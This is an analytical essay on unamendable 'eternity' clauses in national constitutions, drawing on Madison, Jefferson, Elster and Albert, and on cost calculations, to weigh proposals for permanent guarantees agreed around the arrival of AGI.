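# What rigid constitutions show about the long-run cost of unamendable rules

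## Unamendable rules and the proposal for permanent guarantees

A constitution is the body of law that sets up a country's government and limits what it may do. In nearly every country it is harder to change than an ordinary law, and lawyers call this extra difficulty entrenchment. Some constitutions also forbid any amendment to certain provisions, which are called unamendable clauses or eternity clauses. The first modern unamendable clauses date from the American Revolution. Drafters still write them, often just after a dictatorship or a war, to prevent a particular disaster from recurring.

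These clauses are also relevant to planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can. Some people who think about AGI expect a short period in which a few agreements settle how the world runs for a very long time. They would like those agreements to include a handful of permanent guarantees, and one argument in favour is that the guarantees would be so modest that keeping them would never require much sacrifice. National constitutions provide the most experience with rules meant to last this way, and their record can help test whether that would always be true.

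### From ordinary law to the unamendable clause

Laws vary in how entrenched they are. Ordinary laws are the least entrenched, because a legislature can pass one and repeal it the next year by a simple majority. Constitutional law in the United Kingdom and New Zealand is roughly as easy to change. Most other countries require more, usually starting with a supermajority. *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde, 2017), a primer for people drafting constitutions, gives three-fifths and two-thirds as the most common thresholds. The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the fraction. If 60 members of a 100-seat chamber vote for a proposal, 20 vote against and 20 abstain, the proposal has three-quarters of the votes cast but is seven votes short of two-thirds of the membership.

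Many countries add delay. Italy and Jamaica make parliament approve an amendment twice, with about three months in between. The Netherlands holds a general election between the two votes and requires a two-thirds majority in both houses for the second. About 40 per cent of current constitutions provide for referendums on amendments, and Australia, Denmark, Ireland and Japan hold one for every amendment. Federations tend to involve their member states. An amendment to the US Constitution, for example, normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-fourths of the states. Requirements like these add veto players, meaning people or bodies that must agree to a change. Constitutional rigidity means how demanding the formal amendment procedure is as a whole.

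A constitution can make some of its rules harder to amend than others. South Africa's parliament can amend most of the constitution with two-thirds of the National Assembly, but needs three-fourths to amend the founding values, which include human dignity and universal suffrage. In Mauritius, extending the term of parliament beyond five years requires a unanimous legislature and three-fourths of the votes in a referendum. Böckenförde remarks that thresholds this high may make a provision unamendable in practice, and that this may be the intention.

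Unamendable clauses are at the top of the scale. French republicans wrote a famous one in 1884, after more than a decade of quarrels with the monarchists: "The republican form of the government shall not be subject to revision." The current French constitution contains a similar provision. The clause is a good example of a thin guarantee, a permanent promise that covers few matters, because it protects only the republican form of government and leaves the rest of French politics open.

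The constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai (2014) points out that most unamendable clauses do not protect themselves from amendment, and that in practice legislators can amend them. Parliament can therefore change a protected rule in two steps, first amending the clause and then amending the rule itself. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* notes that drafters occasionally prevent this by making the clause unamendable too.

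Constitutions also change in ways other than amendment. An amendment is a change made through the constitution's own procedure. Replacement is the adoption of a new constitution without following that procedure, typically after a revolution. Informal change alters a rule's effect but leaves its text alone, through court rulings, political habit or neglect. Amendment differs from replacement in procedure, not in the size of the change, so even an entirely new constitution can count as an amendment. The Hungarian party Fidesz passed one in 2011, using its two-thirds majority and the ordinary amendment procedure.

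An unamendable clause prevents only amendment. People can still overthrow the constitution that contains it, reinterpret the clause or ignore it, and outsiders never agreed to it. Ukraine's constitution bars any amendment that would violate the country's territorial indivisibility, but Russia took Crimea in 2014 without any change to the text. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, treats this episode as proof that such principles are mostly aspirational.

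### How common the clauses are

The share of constitutions with an unamendable clause depends on which constitutions one counts. Roznai's fullest collection covers 742 national constitutions from 1789 to 2015, of which 212, a little over 28 per cent, had such a clause. Suteu gives higher figures: 82 of 192 constitutions adopted between the Second World War and 2011, or 43 per cent, and 172 of 537 overall, or 32 per cent. Suteu took these figures from an article Roznai published in 2013, so part of the gap arises because Roznai's data collection was at an earlier stage.

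The period covered explains more of the difference between counts. Roznai's *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* reports unamendable provisions in 17 per cent of constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27 per cent of those enacted between 1945 and 1988, and 53 per cent of those enacted between 1989 and 2013. A count weighted towards recent constitutions will therefore be higher than one that goes back to the eighteenth century.

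That does not quite reconcile the figures. If 82 of the 172 clauses belong to the 192 post-war constitutions, the other 345 constitutions had 90 between them, or 26 per cent, well above the 17 per cent that Roznai gives for the years before 1945. Perhaps the two collections differ in what they include as well as in length. Or perhaps the 192 are really the constitutions in force in 2011, when there were about that many states in the world. Böckenförde counts "more than 70" constitutions in force with unamendable provisions, which would fit the second explanation. The difference does not affect what follows. Between a quarter and a third of all the constitutions in these collections had such a clause, and about half of the recent ones do.

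Estimates of how many constitutions have unamendable rules depend more on the definition used than on the date of the count. Hein's *Entrenchment Clauses in the History of Modern Constitutionalism* (2018) uses a dataset of 860 national constitutions from 1776 to 2015, and counts any provision that makes some amendments harder than others or impossible, whether for certain parts of the constitution or in certain circumstances. This includes bans on amendments during a war and the Greek rule that five years must pass between revisions. On that definition, about four in five constitutions in force at the end of 2015 had an entrenchment clause. Outright and general bans on amendment are much rarer. In Europe and post-socialist Central Asia, 19 of 57 constitutions had one. Hein's classification excludes even the German clause, the best known, from this narrower group, because the German constitution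 also provides for its own replacement by one that the German people freely adopt.

Hein's data also show when the clauses arose. New Jersey's constitution of July 1776 had no amendment procedure, but it required every legislator to swear never to vote away annual elections, trial by jury or religious freedom. Delaware followed in September and Georgia in 1777. Europe's first unamendable clause came in 1798, in a short-lived constitution that Napoleon imposed on Switzerland. Norway's clause of 1814, which protects the "spirit" of the constitution, is the oldest still in force. After that, such clauses spread slowly until two bursts of adoption. Ten of the sixteen new German states wrote them in 1946 and 1947, with the Nazi seizure of power fresh in memory, and eleven post-socialist countries did so between 1991 and 2008.

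From the start, unamendable clauses have mainly protected basic features of constitutional government, such as elections, rights and independent courts. In Europe, they most often protect the republican form of government. But the lists of protected provisions have grown. Romania's drafters made the official language unamendable, and Portugal's did the same for the collective ownership of major industries. Over the whole period, drafters have tried to make almost every kind of constitutional provision permanent. European clauses have also become longer and more complex. Drafters who want a short list therefore have to keep resisting the general trend.

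The oldest unamendable clause still in force is a little over two centuries old, and a large share of the rest are less than forty years old. The record therefore offers a good deal of evidence about effects over decades, less about effects over centuries, and no direct evidence about the time spans that writers on AGI have in mind.

### The proposal for permanent guarantees

One version of the proposal, posted online in 2026, starts from the treaty of 1494 in which Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world between them. The negotiators finished within fifteen months of Columbus's return, with no maps of the new lands and accounts of only one voyage. The line they drew is the reason Brazilians speak Portuguese. The post's author fears that once AI systems greatly speed up AI research itself, governments and AI companies will also settle much larger matters quickly and with little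 knowledge. The danger is lock-in, a state in which changing a value, rule or institution has become impossible or very unlikely.

The post proposes "a universal promise not to ruin the future". It argues that people disagree about what a good future looks like, but that nearly everyone could agree on some futures to rule out. Its candidates are immortal sadistic dictators, people forced to live forever against their will, one stagnant culture everywhere for all time, and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. It urges people to start drafting the promise now, because negotiators in a hurry borrow whatever text is available. It also concedes that some of the items may be less obvious than they seem, or may fail in unforeseen ways. One reader replied that lasting decisions of any sort should wait for a long process of reflection, but doubted that humanity would be patient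 enough for one.

All four items on that list are prohibitions. Other permanent guarantees promise people resources, such as an income, land or a share of economic output. Still others allot power by fixing who votes, who holds a seat or who may veto a decision. There are reasons to expect the drawbacks of these two kinds to change differently over time from those of prohibitions.

An unamendable prohibition is a small burden while few people want what it forbids, but the burden can grow if the wording is broad or the forbidden thing becomes worth having. A promise of resources must be funded every year. If it fixes an amount per person, its burden rises with the number of people entitled to it and falls as the economy grows. A fixed share of output keeps pace with the economy regardless of need. Portugal's 1976 constitution contained something close to such a guarantee, because it made the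 collectivisation of the main means of production and of land unamendable. After the country joined the European Communities in 1986, its politicians found the commitment confining and rewrote the unamendable list by ordinary amendment to protect a mixed economy instead.

An allotment of power gives somebody a position to defend, though it may cost the treasury nothing. In Maryland in 1776, delegates from the conservative Eastern Shore secured six of the state's fifteen senators and a rule that provisions concerning their region could change only with a two-thirds vote of each chamber. In practice, this let them block any such change that would have hurt them.

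The categories overlap. The ban on immortal dictators, for example, is worded as a prohibition but works as a rule about who may hold power and for how long, much like the presidential term limits that the constitution of Honduras makes unamendable. The history of term limits is therefore probably a better first guide to the ban's long-run harms than the history of rights.

### What a permanent rule can cost

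The long-run cost of a rule has three parts: what people spend or give up to comply with it, the better arrangements it blocks, and the effort or conflict needed to escape it once people no longer accept it. Complying with the French republic clause takes almost no sacrifice, because few people in France want a king. The clause blocks a better arrangement only if a monarchy would be better. Escaping it would require the two-step amendment, if French institutions tolerated that, or a new constitution.

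An unamendable term limit that stops a president from staying in office for life is serving its purpose. Blocking a change does harm only if the change would have been an improvement, and people at the time will often disagree about whether it would be.

Drafters most easily overlook how hard it is to escape an unamendable rule, because the difficulty has no effect until somebody tries. In *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, Roznai sets out the objection that closing every lawful route to change encourages people to seek unlawful and revolutionary ones. Roznai thinks the objection loses much of its force if an unamendable clause binds only the bodies that hold the power of amendment and leaves the people free to make a new constitution. That is a fair answer about legitimacy, but making a new constitution is still difficult. Böckenförde writes that if an unamendable provision becomes untenable, nobody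 can repair it "without breaking the whole constitutional settlement".

An unamendable rule that does little harm when it is adopted can do much more later, even though its wording stays the same. Circumstances change, as they did in Portugal, and so do interpretations, especially when the wording is open-ended. Suteu's *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024) describes how Turkish courts banned Kurdish and religious parties in the name of unamendable territorial integrity and secularism. Commitments about the character of the state had come to limit who could stand for election.

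The risk that an unamendable guarantee will become harmful also grows with time. Suppose that each guarantee on a list has the same small chance *p* of becoming seriously harmful in any given year, and that these chances are independent. The probability that all *n* guarantees are still harmless after *T* years is then (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). If *p* is one in a thousand, for illustration, a single guarantee has about a 10 per cent chance of becoming harmful within a century and a 63 per cent chance within a millennium. With five guarantees, the chance that at least one becomes harmful reaches 63 per cent in two hundred years. Halving the list doubles the time it takes to reach a given level of risk, but under these assumptions even a single permanent guarantee will almost certainly become harmful eventually.

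A defender of permanent guarantees need not accept the assumption that *p* stays above zero. It is hard to describe a world in which designing minds to lie about their suffering would be a good idea, and if there is no such world, a ban on doing so could be permanent and do almost no harm. The disagreement is then about whether drafters can tell in advance which rules will never need to change, and whether the wording of those rules will keep its meaning through several generations of interpretation.

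## The case that a few permanent guarantees stay cheap

People who expect permanent guarantees to have few long-run drawbacks are defending only a short list of minimal guarantees that hardly anyone will ever want to break. They can accept that a badly chosen one would do harm. They also point out that permanence has benefits, because people can plan around a rule they know will last. For a good list, those benefits might outweigh the drawbacks.

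Even writers who worry about burdening later generations tend to accept part of this argument. In *The Aspirational Constitution*, Dorf (2012) starts from the idea that a constitution burdens future generations by limiting their freedom to choose policies, but accepts that simple ground rules, such as politicians' terms of office, can easily be worth that burden.

### Madison's defence of stability

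In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years. Madison replied in a letter of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was a great one but would work badly in practice. He thought a constitution that came up for renewal so often would lose the respect people give to old institutions. The renewals might also create new factions, and the country could be left without a government if the constitution expired before anyone had agreed on a replacement.

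Expiring laws worried Madison just as much, since most property rights depend on ordinary law. Passing a law is usually harder than blocking one, which protects people from oppressive new laws. But if every law expired on a fixed date, the same difficulty would let a group strong enough to block renewal wipe out existing property rights. Madison predicted that property would lose value as the date approached and that people would work less steadily.

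James Madison thought that one generation could fairly leave obligations to the next. A country that borrows money to repel an invasion spares its descendants the effects of conquest, and the debt may take longer to repay than the nineteen years Thomas Jefferson proposed as a limit. Madison considered such obligations fair if the living owed no more than they had gained from earlier generations. Defenders of permanent guarantees could adopt the same test, but a guarantee would have to meet it in every later generation.

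Two years earlier, in *Federalist, no. 49*, Madison had criticised a different plan of Jefferson's, under which any two of the three branches of government could call a convention to alter the constitution or correct breaches of it. He argued that every appeal to the people would imply a defect in the government, and that frequent appeals would wear away the "veneration, which time bestows on every thing" and stir up public passions. Americans had written their first state constitutions during the Revolution, when danger held back ordinary quarrels and people trusted their leaders, and Madison did not expect conditions that favourable again. His greatest objection was that legislators, who had the most friends and relations among the voters, would win seats in the conventions and then judge their own conduct.

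If good moments for making fundamental rules are rare, a generation that gets one has a reason to make its rules last. It is doubtful that the years around the arrival of AGI will be such a moment. The person who proposed the "universal promise" fears they will be a time of haste and ignorance.

Madison was also defending long-lived rules, which is a weaker position than defending unamendable ones. In the *Federalist* essay he agreed that the constitution should keep open a way to appeal to the people "for certain great and extraordinary occasions". In the letter he wanted American legislators to keep Jefferson's principle in view, to restrain them from imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens on their successors. He argued that people who do not object to an inherited constitution tacitly consent to it. That argument is much more convincing when objecting could lead to a change. Under an unamendable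 clause, people may stay silent because they see no point in objecting.

### How giving up an option can help

Madison's argument is about what people lose when rules keep changing. The theory of precommitment adds that someone can gain by deliberately giving up an option. *Ulises revisitado*, an essay by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, explains the idea for individuals first. A person who expects to abandon a plan when the time comes acts now to penalize or prevent the unwanted choice. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without going to them. Elster also describes a clinic in Denver where patients with a cocaine addiction could write a letter confessing to it and leave it with the staff, who would post it if a random test found cocaine. One patient, a doctor, addressed the letter to the state board of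 medical examiners.

Ulysses and the doctor were guarding against their own weakness. Precommitment can also help people who have no such weakness, because it gives others a reason to believe them. In one of Elster's examples, a firm wants its workers to expect layoffs in order of seniority, because workers who feel secure stay longer, which raises productivity. But if business turns bad, the firm will want to dismiss its least productive workers instead. The workers know this, so they do not believe a promise to follow seniority, and they leave more often. The firm can make the promise believable by letting them form a union strong enough to enforce it. The firm then loses some freedom over whom to dismiss, and the union will probably ask for higher wages too, but the firm gains a more stable workforce than it could otherwise have had.

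The legal theorist Stephen Holmes applies similar reasoning to governments. He points out in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012) that a government can borrow at relatively low interest if it credibly commits to repaying its loans, so the powerful may want to bind themselves even when nobody is pressing them to. He argues more generally in his earlier book *Passions and Constraint* that a limited government can be more powerful than an unlimited one. Holmes also argues that a population needs something like majority rule before it can decide anything as a group, so it is misleading to call that rule a restriction on what the group wants. Madison had made a related point to Jefferson, that majority rule itself depends on an agreement each new generation tacitly accepts.

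A permanent guarantee could benefit the country that gives it. If a weaker country were certain that a stronger one would never try to destroy it, it would have less reason to arm itself or strike first, so the stronger country would be safer.

However, most of the benefits in these examples do not require permanence. A lender needs the borrower's promise to last as long as the loan, and a worker needs the seniority rule to last for a career. Extending either promise from fifty years to five hundred would add little for the people relying on it, while the risk that it becomes harmful would keep growing. The case for permanence is stronger where people care about their distant descendants, or where a single breach could not be undone.

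Elster himself later doubted how well the theory fits whole societies. He had interpreted several democratic institutions, including independent central banks and periodic elections, as forms of precommitment, but concluded in the later essay that he had taken the idea more seriously than it deserved. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this too extreme, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

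Elster's first illustration is the French constitution of 1791, which barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless it requested or authorised them. Louis XVI had twice threatened the constituent assembly with troops in 1789, and he had no part in making the rule. Elster then imagines an assembly in which 51 per cent of the members favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority. Before they do, they can write those rights into the constitution and require a two-thirds vote to remove them. This requirement binds the current minority and the future majority, but hardly binds the members who voted for it.

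Ulysses had sailors to restrain him and the doctor had a clinic, but a society has no outside enforcer except international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Binding a society too tightly can also backfire. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought it safer to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government eternal. Tocqueville compared the French to lunatics who should not be tied up in case the restraint enrages them. Holmes adds that a people without decision rules cannot give orders at all, whereas Ulysses could give orders and expect obedience before he was tied to the mast.

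These doubts count more against the claim that later generations have bound themselves than against the claim that binding rules can be useful. Elster separates why people adopt a rule from the effects it has, and a rule that one faction imposes on another may still benefit both. He also accepts that real self-binding happens, as when Hungary's constituent assembly created a constitutional court in 1989 and 1990 with the power to strike down parliament's own laws. Effects matter more than motives in determining how burdensome a guarantee is, though rules that one side imposes on another are probably more likely to provoke attempts to escape them.

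### Agreements that have to come early

Fin Moorhouse makes a more recent argument in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to a post-AGI world. Moorhouse answers those who want lasting decisions to wait for reflection by arguing that some agreements are possible only while the parties are still uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but afterwards it is too late to make one.

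In the main example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner would hold 10,000 units and the loser 1. Alternatively, the two could agree beforehand to hold 5,000 each.

The gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average, so a power that cared only about the average would have no reason to accept the deal. Moorhouse assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so that going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The utility of *r* units is then log₁₀ *r*, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. An even chance of each has an expected utility of 2, the same as holding 100 units for certain. The deal gives each side fifty times that amount.

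If one side's chance of winning is *p*, its gamble is worth 10^(4*p*) units and the other side's is worth 10^(4(1 − *p*)). What remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to give up its gamble is the surplus:

*S*(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

The surplus is 98 per cent of the total at even odds, 60 per cent if one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and under 9 per cent if that chance is 99 per cent. Both sides would accept an even split only while neither has more than about a 92 per cent chance. The curve is concave, so a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it. News about who is ahead could move the odds either way, so the two sides should expect the surplus to shrink as they wait.

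The result depends heavily on how much the powers dislike risk. If utility were the square root of resources, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units, and the deal would be about twice as good as the gamble instead of fifty times as good. A government that wanted above all to finish ahead of the others might still refuse the deal.

The same reasoning could support a guaranteed minimum for everyone. People who do not know whether AGI will make them rich or poor have a reason to insure one another, and those who become rich will have less reason to agree later. If so, a guarantee could be easy to negotiate early but very hard to obtain afterwards.

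Moorhouse suggests several safeguards instead of signing everything at once. Great powers, for example, could renegotiate their deals in stages. The first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within twenty years and commit both sides to negotiate again towards the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had a provision for review after thirty years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. The drawback is that whichever side is stronger when they renegotiate will get better terms, so both may race to be that side.

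A later judge, perhaps an AI model the parties had agreed on, could void a private deal if one of them had seriously misjudged it given what was knowable at the time. The judge would have to distinguish a real mistake from the regret of someone who lost a fair bet. Society could also cap what anyone may commit in such deals, for instance at 10 per cent of a person's eventual claim on future resources, which would limit the damage from the worst decisions.

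Moorhouse concedes that the main worry about early deals is that people would make extremely consequential decisions before they are wise enough. The paper compares this to the reasons for not letting children take on debt or get married. It also cites the vouchers that the Russian government gave its citizens in the 1990s, each representing a share of national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about shares, sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

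This concession makes it harder to justify permanent guarantees as precommitment. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the sailors know which Ulysses to trust. In the story they should trust the earlier one, because the song will impair his judgement. Moorhouse expects understanding to improve quickly as AI advances, and if it does, the later judgement is usually the better one to trust. Allowing an agreement to be renegotiated or voided gives that later judgement some authority, but also makes the agreement less permanent. The argument is therefore a good one for committing early but a much weaker one for committing forever.

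A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken past deals. Moorhouse suggests that AI systems might enforce the terms, even against the side that built them, and is unsure but more hopeful than not that something like this would work.

### What a promise of one per cent would cost

A prohibition may need no budget, so promises of resources are a harder test of whether guarantees stay cheap. The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a guarantee costs 1 per cent of a country's output at the start and that output grows by 3 per cent a year after inflation. If the number of recipients grows at a rate *n*, the payment to each at a rate *w*, and output at a rate *g*, then the guarantee's share of output after *t* years is

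1% × [(1 + *n*)(1 + *w*) / (1 + *g*)]^*t*

The result depends mostly on how the drafters define the payment.

| Terms of the guarantee | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixed in real terms | 0.23% | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| Payment per head follows average income, recipients a constant share of the population | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Payment per head fixed in real terms, recipients grow by 4% a year | 1.6% | 2.6% | 6.9% |

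The first row best supports the view that guarantees stay cheap, because output is about nineteen times larger after a century while the bill is the same. In the third row, the number of recipients grows only one percentage point faster than output, and the cost is still modest after a hundred years. But it would absorb all output after about 480 years, so people would have to change or abandon the promise well before then.

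If the number of recipients grew by 4 per cent a year, there would be fifty times as many after a century. That would be extraordinary for a human population, but it is easier to imagine if courts extended a small group's guarantee to more people, or if the guarantee came to cover digital minds that people could copy.

The calculation assumes steadier growth than ever occurs. If output stopped growing altogether, the guarantee in the third row would take about half of output after a century. The figures also count only the payments, and leave out the recipients' gains and the costs of blocked alternatives and of escaping the guarantee.

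The fixed guarantee becomes so cheap because it becomes worth so little compared with other incomes. If the population stayed the same size, a payment that began at half the average income would be under 3 per cent of the average a century later. Recipients would press for more, and they might succeed, especially if the rules allowed increases but not cuts. Elster notes that the Romanian and Hungarian constitutions let legislators extend protected rights but never restrict them. If a guaranteed payment worked that way, each increase would be permanent too, and the cost could rise much faster than the original terms implied.

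Drafters could prevent this by borrowing Moorhouse's idea of a cap and limiting the total to a fixed share of output. The recipients would then bear the risk. With a cap of 1 per cent and the growth rates in the third row, each payment would fall to about 38 per cent of its original value after a century.

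## The case that permanence grows costly

A capped payment stays affordable because its drafters foresaw the problem and set a limit. People who expect permanent rules to grow burdensome doubt that drafters can usually do this. They can grant that many old rules are good, but they worry that once the people who accepted a rule have died and their circumstances have passed, a ban on amendment removes the ordinary way to update it.

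### Jefferson's nineteen years

The classic statement of this view is *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), which prompted Madison's defence of stability. Jefferson began from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it and enjoy what it yields but do not own it. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls this principle a cliché by Jefferson's day, though an important one. Jefferson used it to calculate that a constitution should expire after 19 years.

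Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members are all born on one day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he then asked how long it takes for half the adults alive at a given moment to die. He took a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at 23,994 deaths, and imagined a country with that many births a year. That country would have 617,703 inhabitants, 348,417 of them over 21, and half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this to 19 years and concluded that no nation could validly extend a debt beyond that term.

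The figure depends on the death rate. If everyone lived to exactly 80, the same method would give about 29 and a half years. The method also assumes a population of constant size, in which the original adults become a minority once half of them have died. In a growing population, newcomers would outnumber them sooner, possibly well before the rule's term was up.

Jefferson first applied this principle to debt. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed from Genoa on condition that France pay no interest for nineteen years and 12.5 per cent a year for ever after. The borrowers would have spent the money and left the whole cost to their successors, who in Jefferson's view would owe nothing. He then argued that constitutions and laws also expire after nineteen years, and that enforcing them for longer is "an act of force and not of right". A legislature could therefore take back land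 granted to the church in perpetuity, or abolish hereditary offices and permanent monopolies, and would compensate the holders only out of generosity.

Jefferson expected the reply that later generations can always repeal what they dislike. He answered that a power of repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if majorities could always get their way, and that factions, bribery and unequal representation often stop them. Later generations have no power to repeal an unamendable clause, so his objection applies to it more strongly.

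Jefferson did want one permanent rule, which would keep a generation from burdening its successors with debt. He suggested that the French declare in their new constitution that neither the legislature nor the nation itself could contract debts it could not repay within nineteen years. He regarded this limit as a law of nature rather than one generation's choice.

### Consent, foresight and pressure

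Writers who cite Jefferson often conflate three arguments against an unamendable rule: later people never consented to it, its drafters could not foresee later circumstances, and a ban on change builds pressure for evasion or revolt. These arguments need to be separated because they have different implications for a list that forbids only atrocities.

Jefferson restated the argument from consent in 1816, writing that each generation is as independent of the one before it as that one was of all earlier generations. The argument applies regardless of a rule's content, since a ban on torture binds people who never agreed to it just as much as an established church does.

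The argument's breadth is also its weakness. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations*, shows that Jefferson's rule cannot secure the consent it requires. People who come of age just after a vote must wait up to nineteen years for the next one. People who never agreed to majority rule have not consented either, whatever the result. Voting every four years would shorten the wait but make upheaval more frequent.

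Agmon also considers hypothetical consent, the consent a reasonable person would give. Under this standard nobody has to be asked, so Jefferson's periodic votes are unnecessary. The standard also favours short lists of prohibitions. It is easy to believe that any reasonable person would agree to a ban on torture, but much harder to believe that they would agree to a particular division of land or parliamentary seats. So although the strict version of the consent argument rules out an atrocity ban along with nearly all other law, the relaxed version probably allows one.

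Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue that the dead can rule the living through intermediaries. Some philosophers doubt that the dead can rule the living, in which case nobody needs to consent to their rule. On Magaña and González-Ricoy's account, earlier generations try to guide later conduct, and later officials treat the inherited law as a reason to act and have the power to enforce it. How tightly an old rule binds therefore depends partly on living officials.

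The argument from foresight concerns what lawmakers can know. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Samuel Kercheval*, also of 1816, Jefferson wrote of his own generation that "forty years of experience in government is worth a century of book-reading", and argued that laws had to keep pace with the human mind. He was milder by then, saying that he did not favour frequent, untried changes and that people learn to live with moderate imperfections. González-Ricoy's *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism* (2016) likewise separates the threat to later generations' sovereignty from the difficulty of adapting a constitution to new circumstances. The second problem can harm even people who fully agreed with a rule when they inherited it.

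How much foresight a rule needs depends on what it covers. A promise to keep industry in public hands relies on predictions about economics and the country's future trading partners. A ban on torture relies on very few such predictions, but its drafters still have to be right about morality, and drafters have been badly wrong. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert points out in The Sun Magazine's *Made to Be Broken* that the US Constitution shielded the slave trade from amendment for two decades. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. If the drafters had made that protection permanent, opponents of the trade would have had no lawful way to end it. Because the clause protected an atrocity, it is poor evidence against permanent bans on atrocities, but it is a better reason not to assume that whatever a founding generation makes permanent will be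 decent.

In an 1816 letter, Jefferson proposed that small local assemblies vote on whether to revise the constitution. If the authorities closed that route, he warned, the demand for change "will make itself heard through that of force". *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2017) raises the same worry, and Roznai sets it out as an objection to unamendable clauses.

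Pressure to change a permanent rule comes from people who want what it forbids. A permanent division of land or offices creates losers on the first day, and their numbers can grow as the population shifts. A ban on sadistic dictators usually has few opponents. If it gains many, the resulting conflict does real harm, but it happens because the ban is working as intended. Evasion seems the more likely danger for this kind of rule. A government that wants to torture prisoners will usually find it easier to call the treatment something else than to campaign for repeal.

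### Albert's alternative to eternity clauses

The contributors to that journal issue agree that eternity clauses are undesirable but accept that a temporary bar on amendment may be justified. Albert's contribution, *Constitutional Handcuffs*, proposes the most detailed alternative.

Albert distinguishes three purposes of unamendable clauses. Preservative entrenchment keeps an existing feature of the state, such as federalism or secularism. Transformational entrenchment describes the state as its founders hope it will become, typically by guaranteeing rights that are new to it. Reconciliatory entrenchment helps former enemies share a state by absolving them of past wrongs and ruling out future prosecutions.

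He objects to freezing part of a constitution indefinitely, because citizens then lose the right to redefine themselves and their state. He compares a constitution to handcuffs on its citizens, and an unamendable clause to throwing away the key. He accepts freezing part of a constitution for a time. He also accepts restraining majorities, and lists Nazism, apartheid and the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South, among the reasons for doing it.

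Albert still sees a use for unamendable clauses because they tell citizens and outsiders what a state values most, which he calls their expressive function. His "entrenchment simulator" is meant to keep that function while making the clauses amendable again. Its three parts apply one after another.

The protected rule first goes through a period of induction, during which even a unanimous vote cannot amend it. Comparable temporary bars in constitutions usually last five to ten years. Albert thinks this is too short for new values to take root, and suggests about a generation, though not much more than twenty years.

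When the period ends, the rule does not become an ordinary provision. It keeps a constitutional rank, and the higher the rank, the more agreement an amendment needs. Albert illustrates this with an imaginary federation:

| Protected rule | Each national chamber | State legislatures | Referendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the legislature | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | None |
| Presidential term limits | Three-quarters | Two-thirds | None |
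| Annual balanced budget | Three-quarters | Three-quarters | None |
| Secular state | Three-quarters | Three-quarters | Three-quarters |

The ranking does the expressive work, since anyone can see that this country cares more about secularism than about the number of senators.

The last is sequential approval. In Albert's example, a supermajority of eligible citizens must vote for the amendment twice, five years apart. Most democracies would hold an election in between, so candidates would have to take a position on the amendment. The delay would also give a majority acting in passing anger time to reconsider.

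A rule could bar amendment for twenty years, then require a confirming vote five years after the process begins. For economic or institutional settlements, this looks like an improvement on an eternity clause, at least after the first generation. Before that, it can be stricter. Portugal's politicians rewrote their unamendable commitment to collective ownership soon after 1986. If the twenty-year bar had applied from 1976, they could not have begun until 1996, and the confirming vote would have come in 2001.

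### A weak group against a determined majority

Protecting people whom most of their fellow citizens want to harm is a harder test for the simulator. Suppose a rule protecting a minority has the highest rank, and repealing it requires three-quarters of eligible citizens in both votes. A united minority of 30 per cent could block repeal by itself, but a minority of 10 per cent could not, because the other 90 per cent would be enough to pass it.

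The wording helps small groups somewhat, because when a threshold is based on eligible citizens, everyone who stays at home counts as a no. If turnout were 80 per cent, repeal would need about 94 per cent of the votes cast, and a group with just over 5 per cent of the electorate could block it if all its members voted no. But a determined majority is unlikely to stay at home. A small group might do better if its members were concentrated in a few places, since control of more than a quarter of the state legislatures would also give it a veto.

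Otherwise the group gets a delay, with absolute protection for about twenty years and at least five years' warning after that. This would be valuable against a sudden panic but much less so against settled hatred. The Jim Crow laws lasted for more than half a century, far longer than Albert's five-year pause.

A majority could also get around the thresholds by first taking the vote away from the minority and then holding both referendums without them. To prevent this, drafters would have to rank the amendment procedure and the rules on who may vote at least as high as the rule they are protecting.

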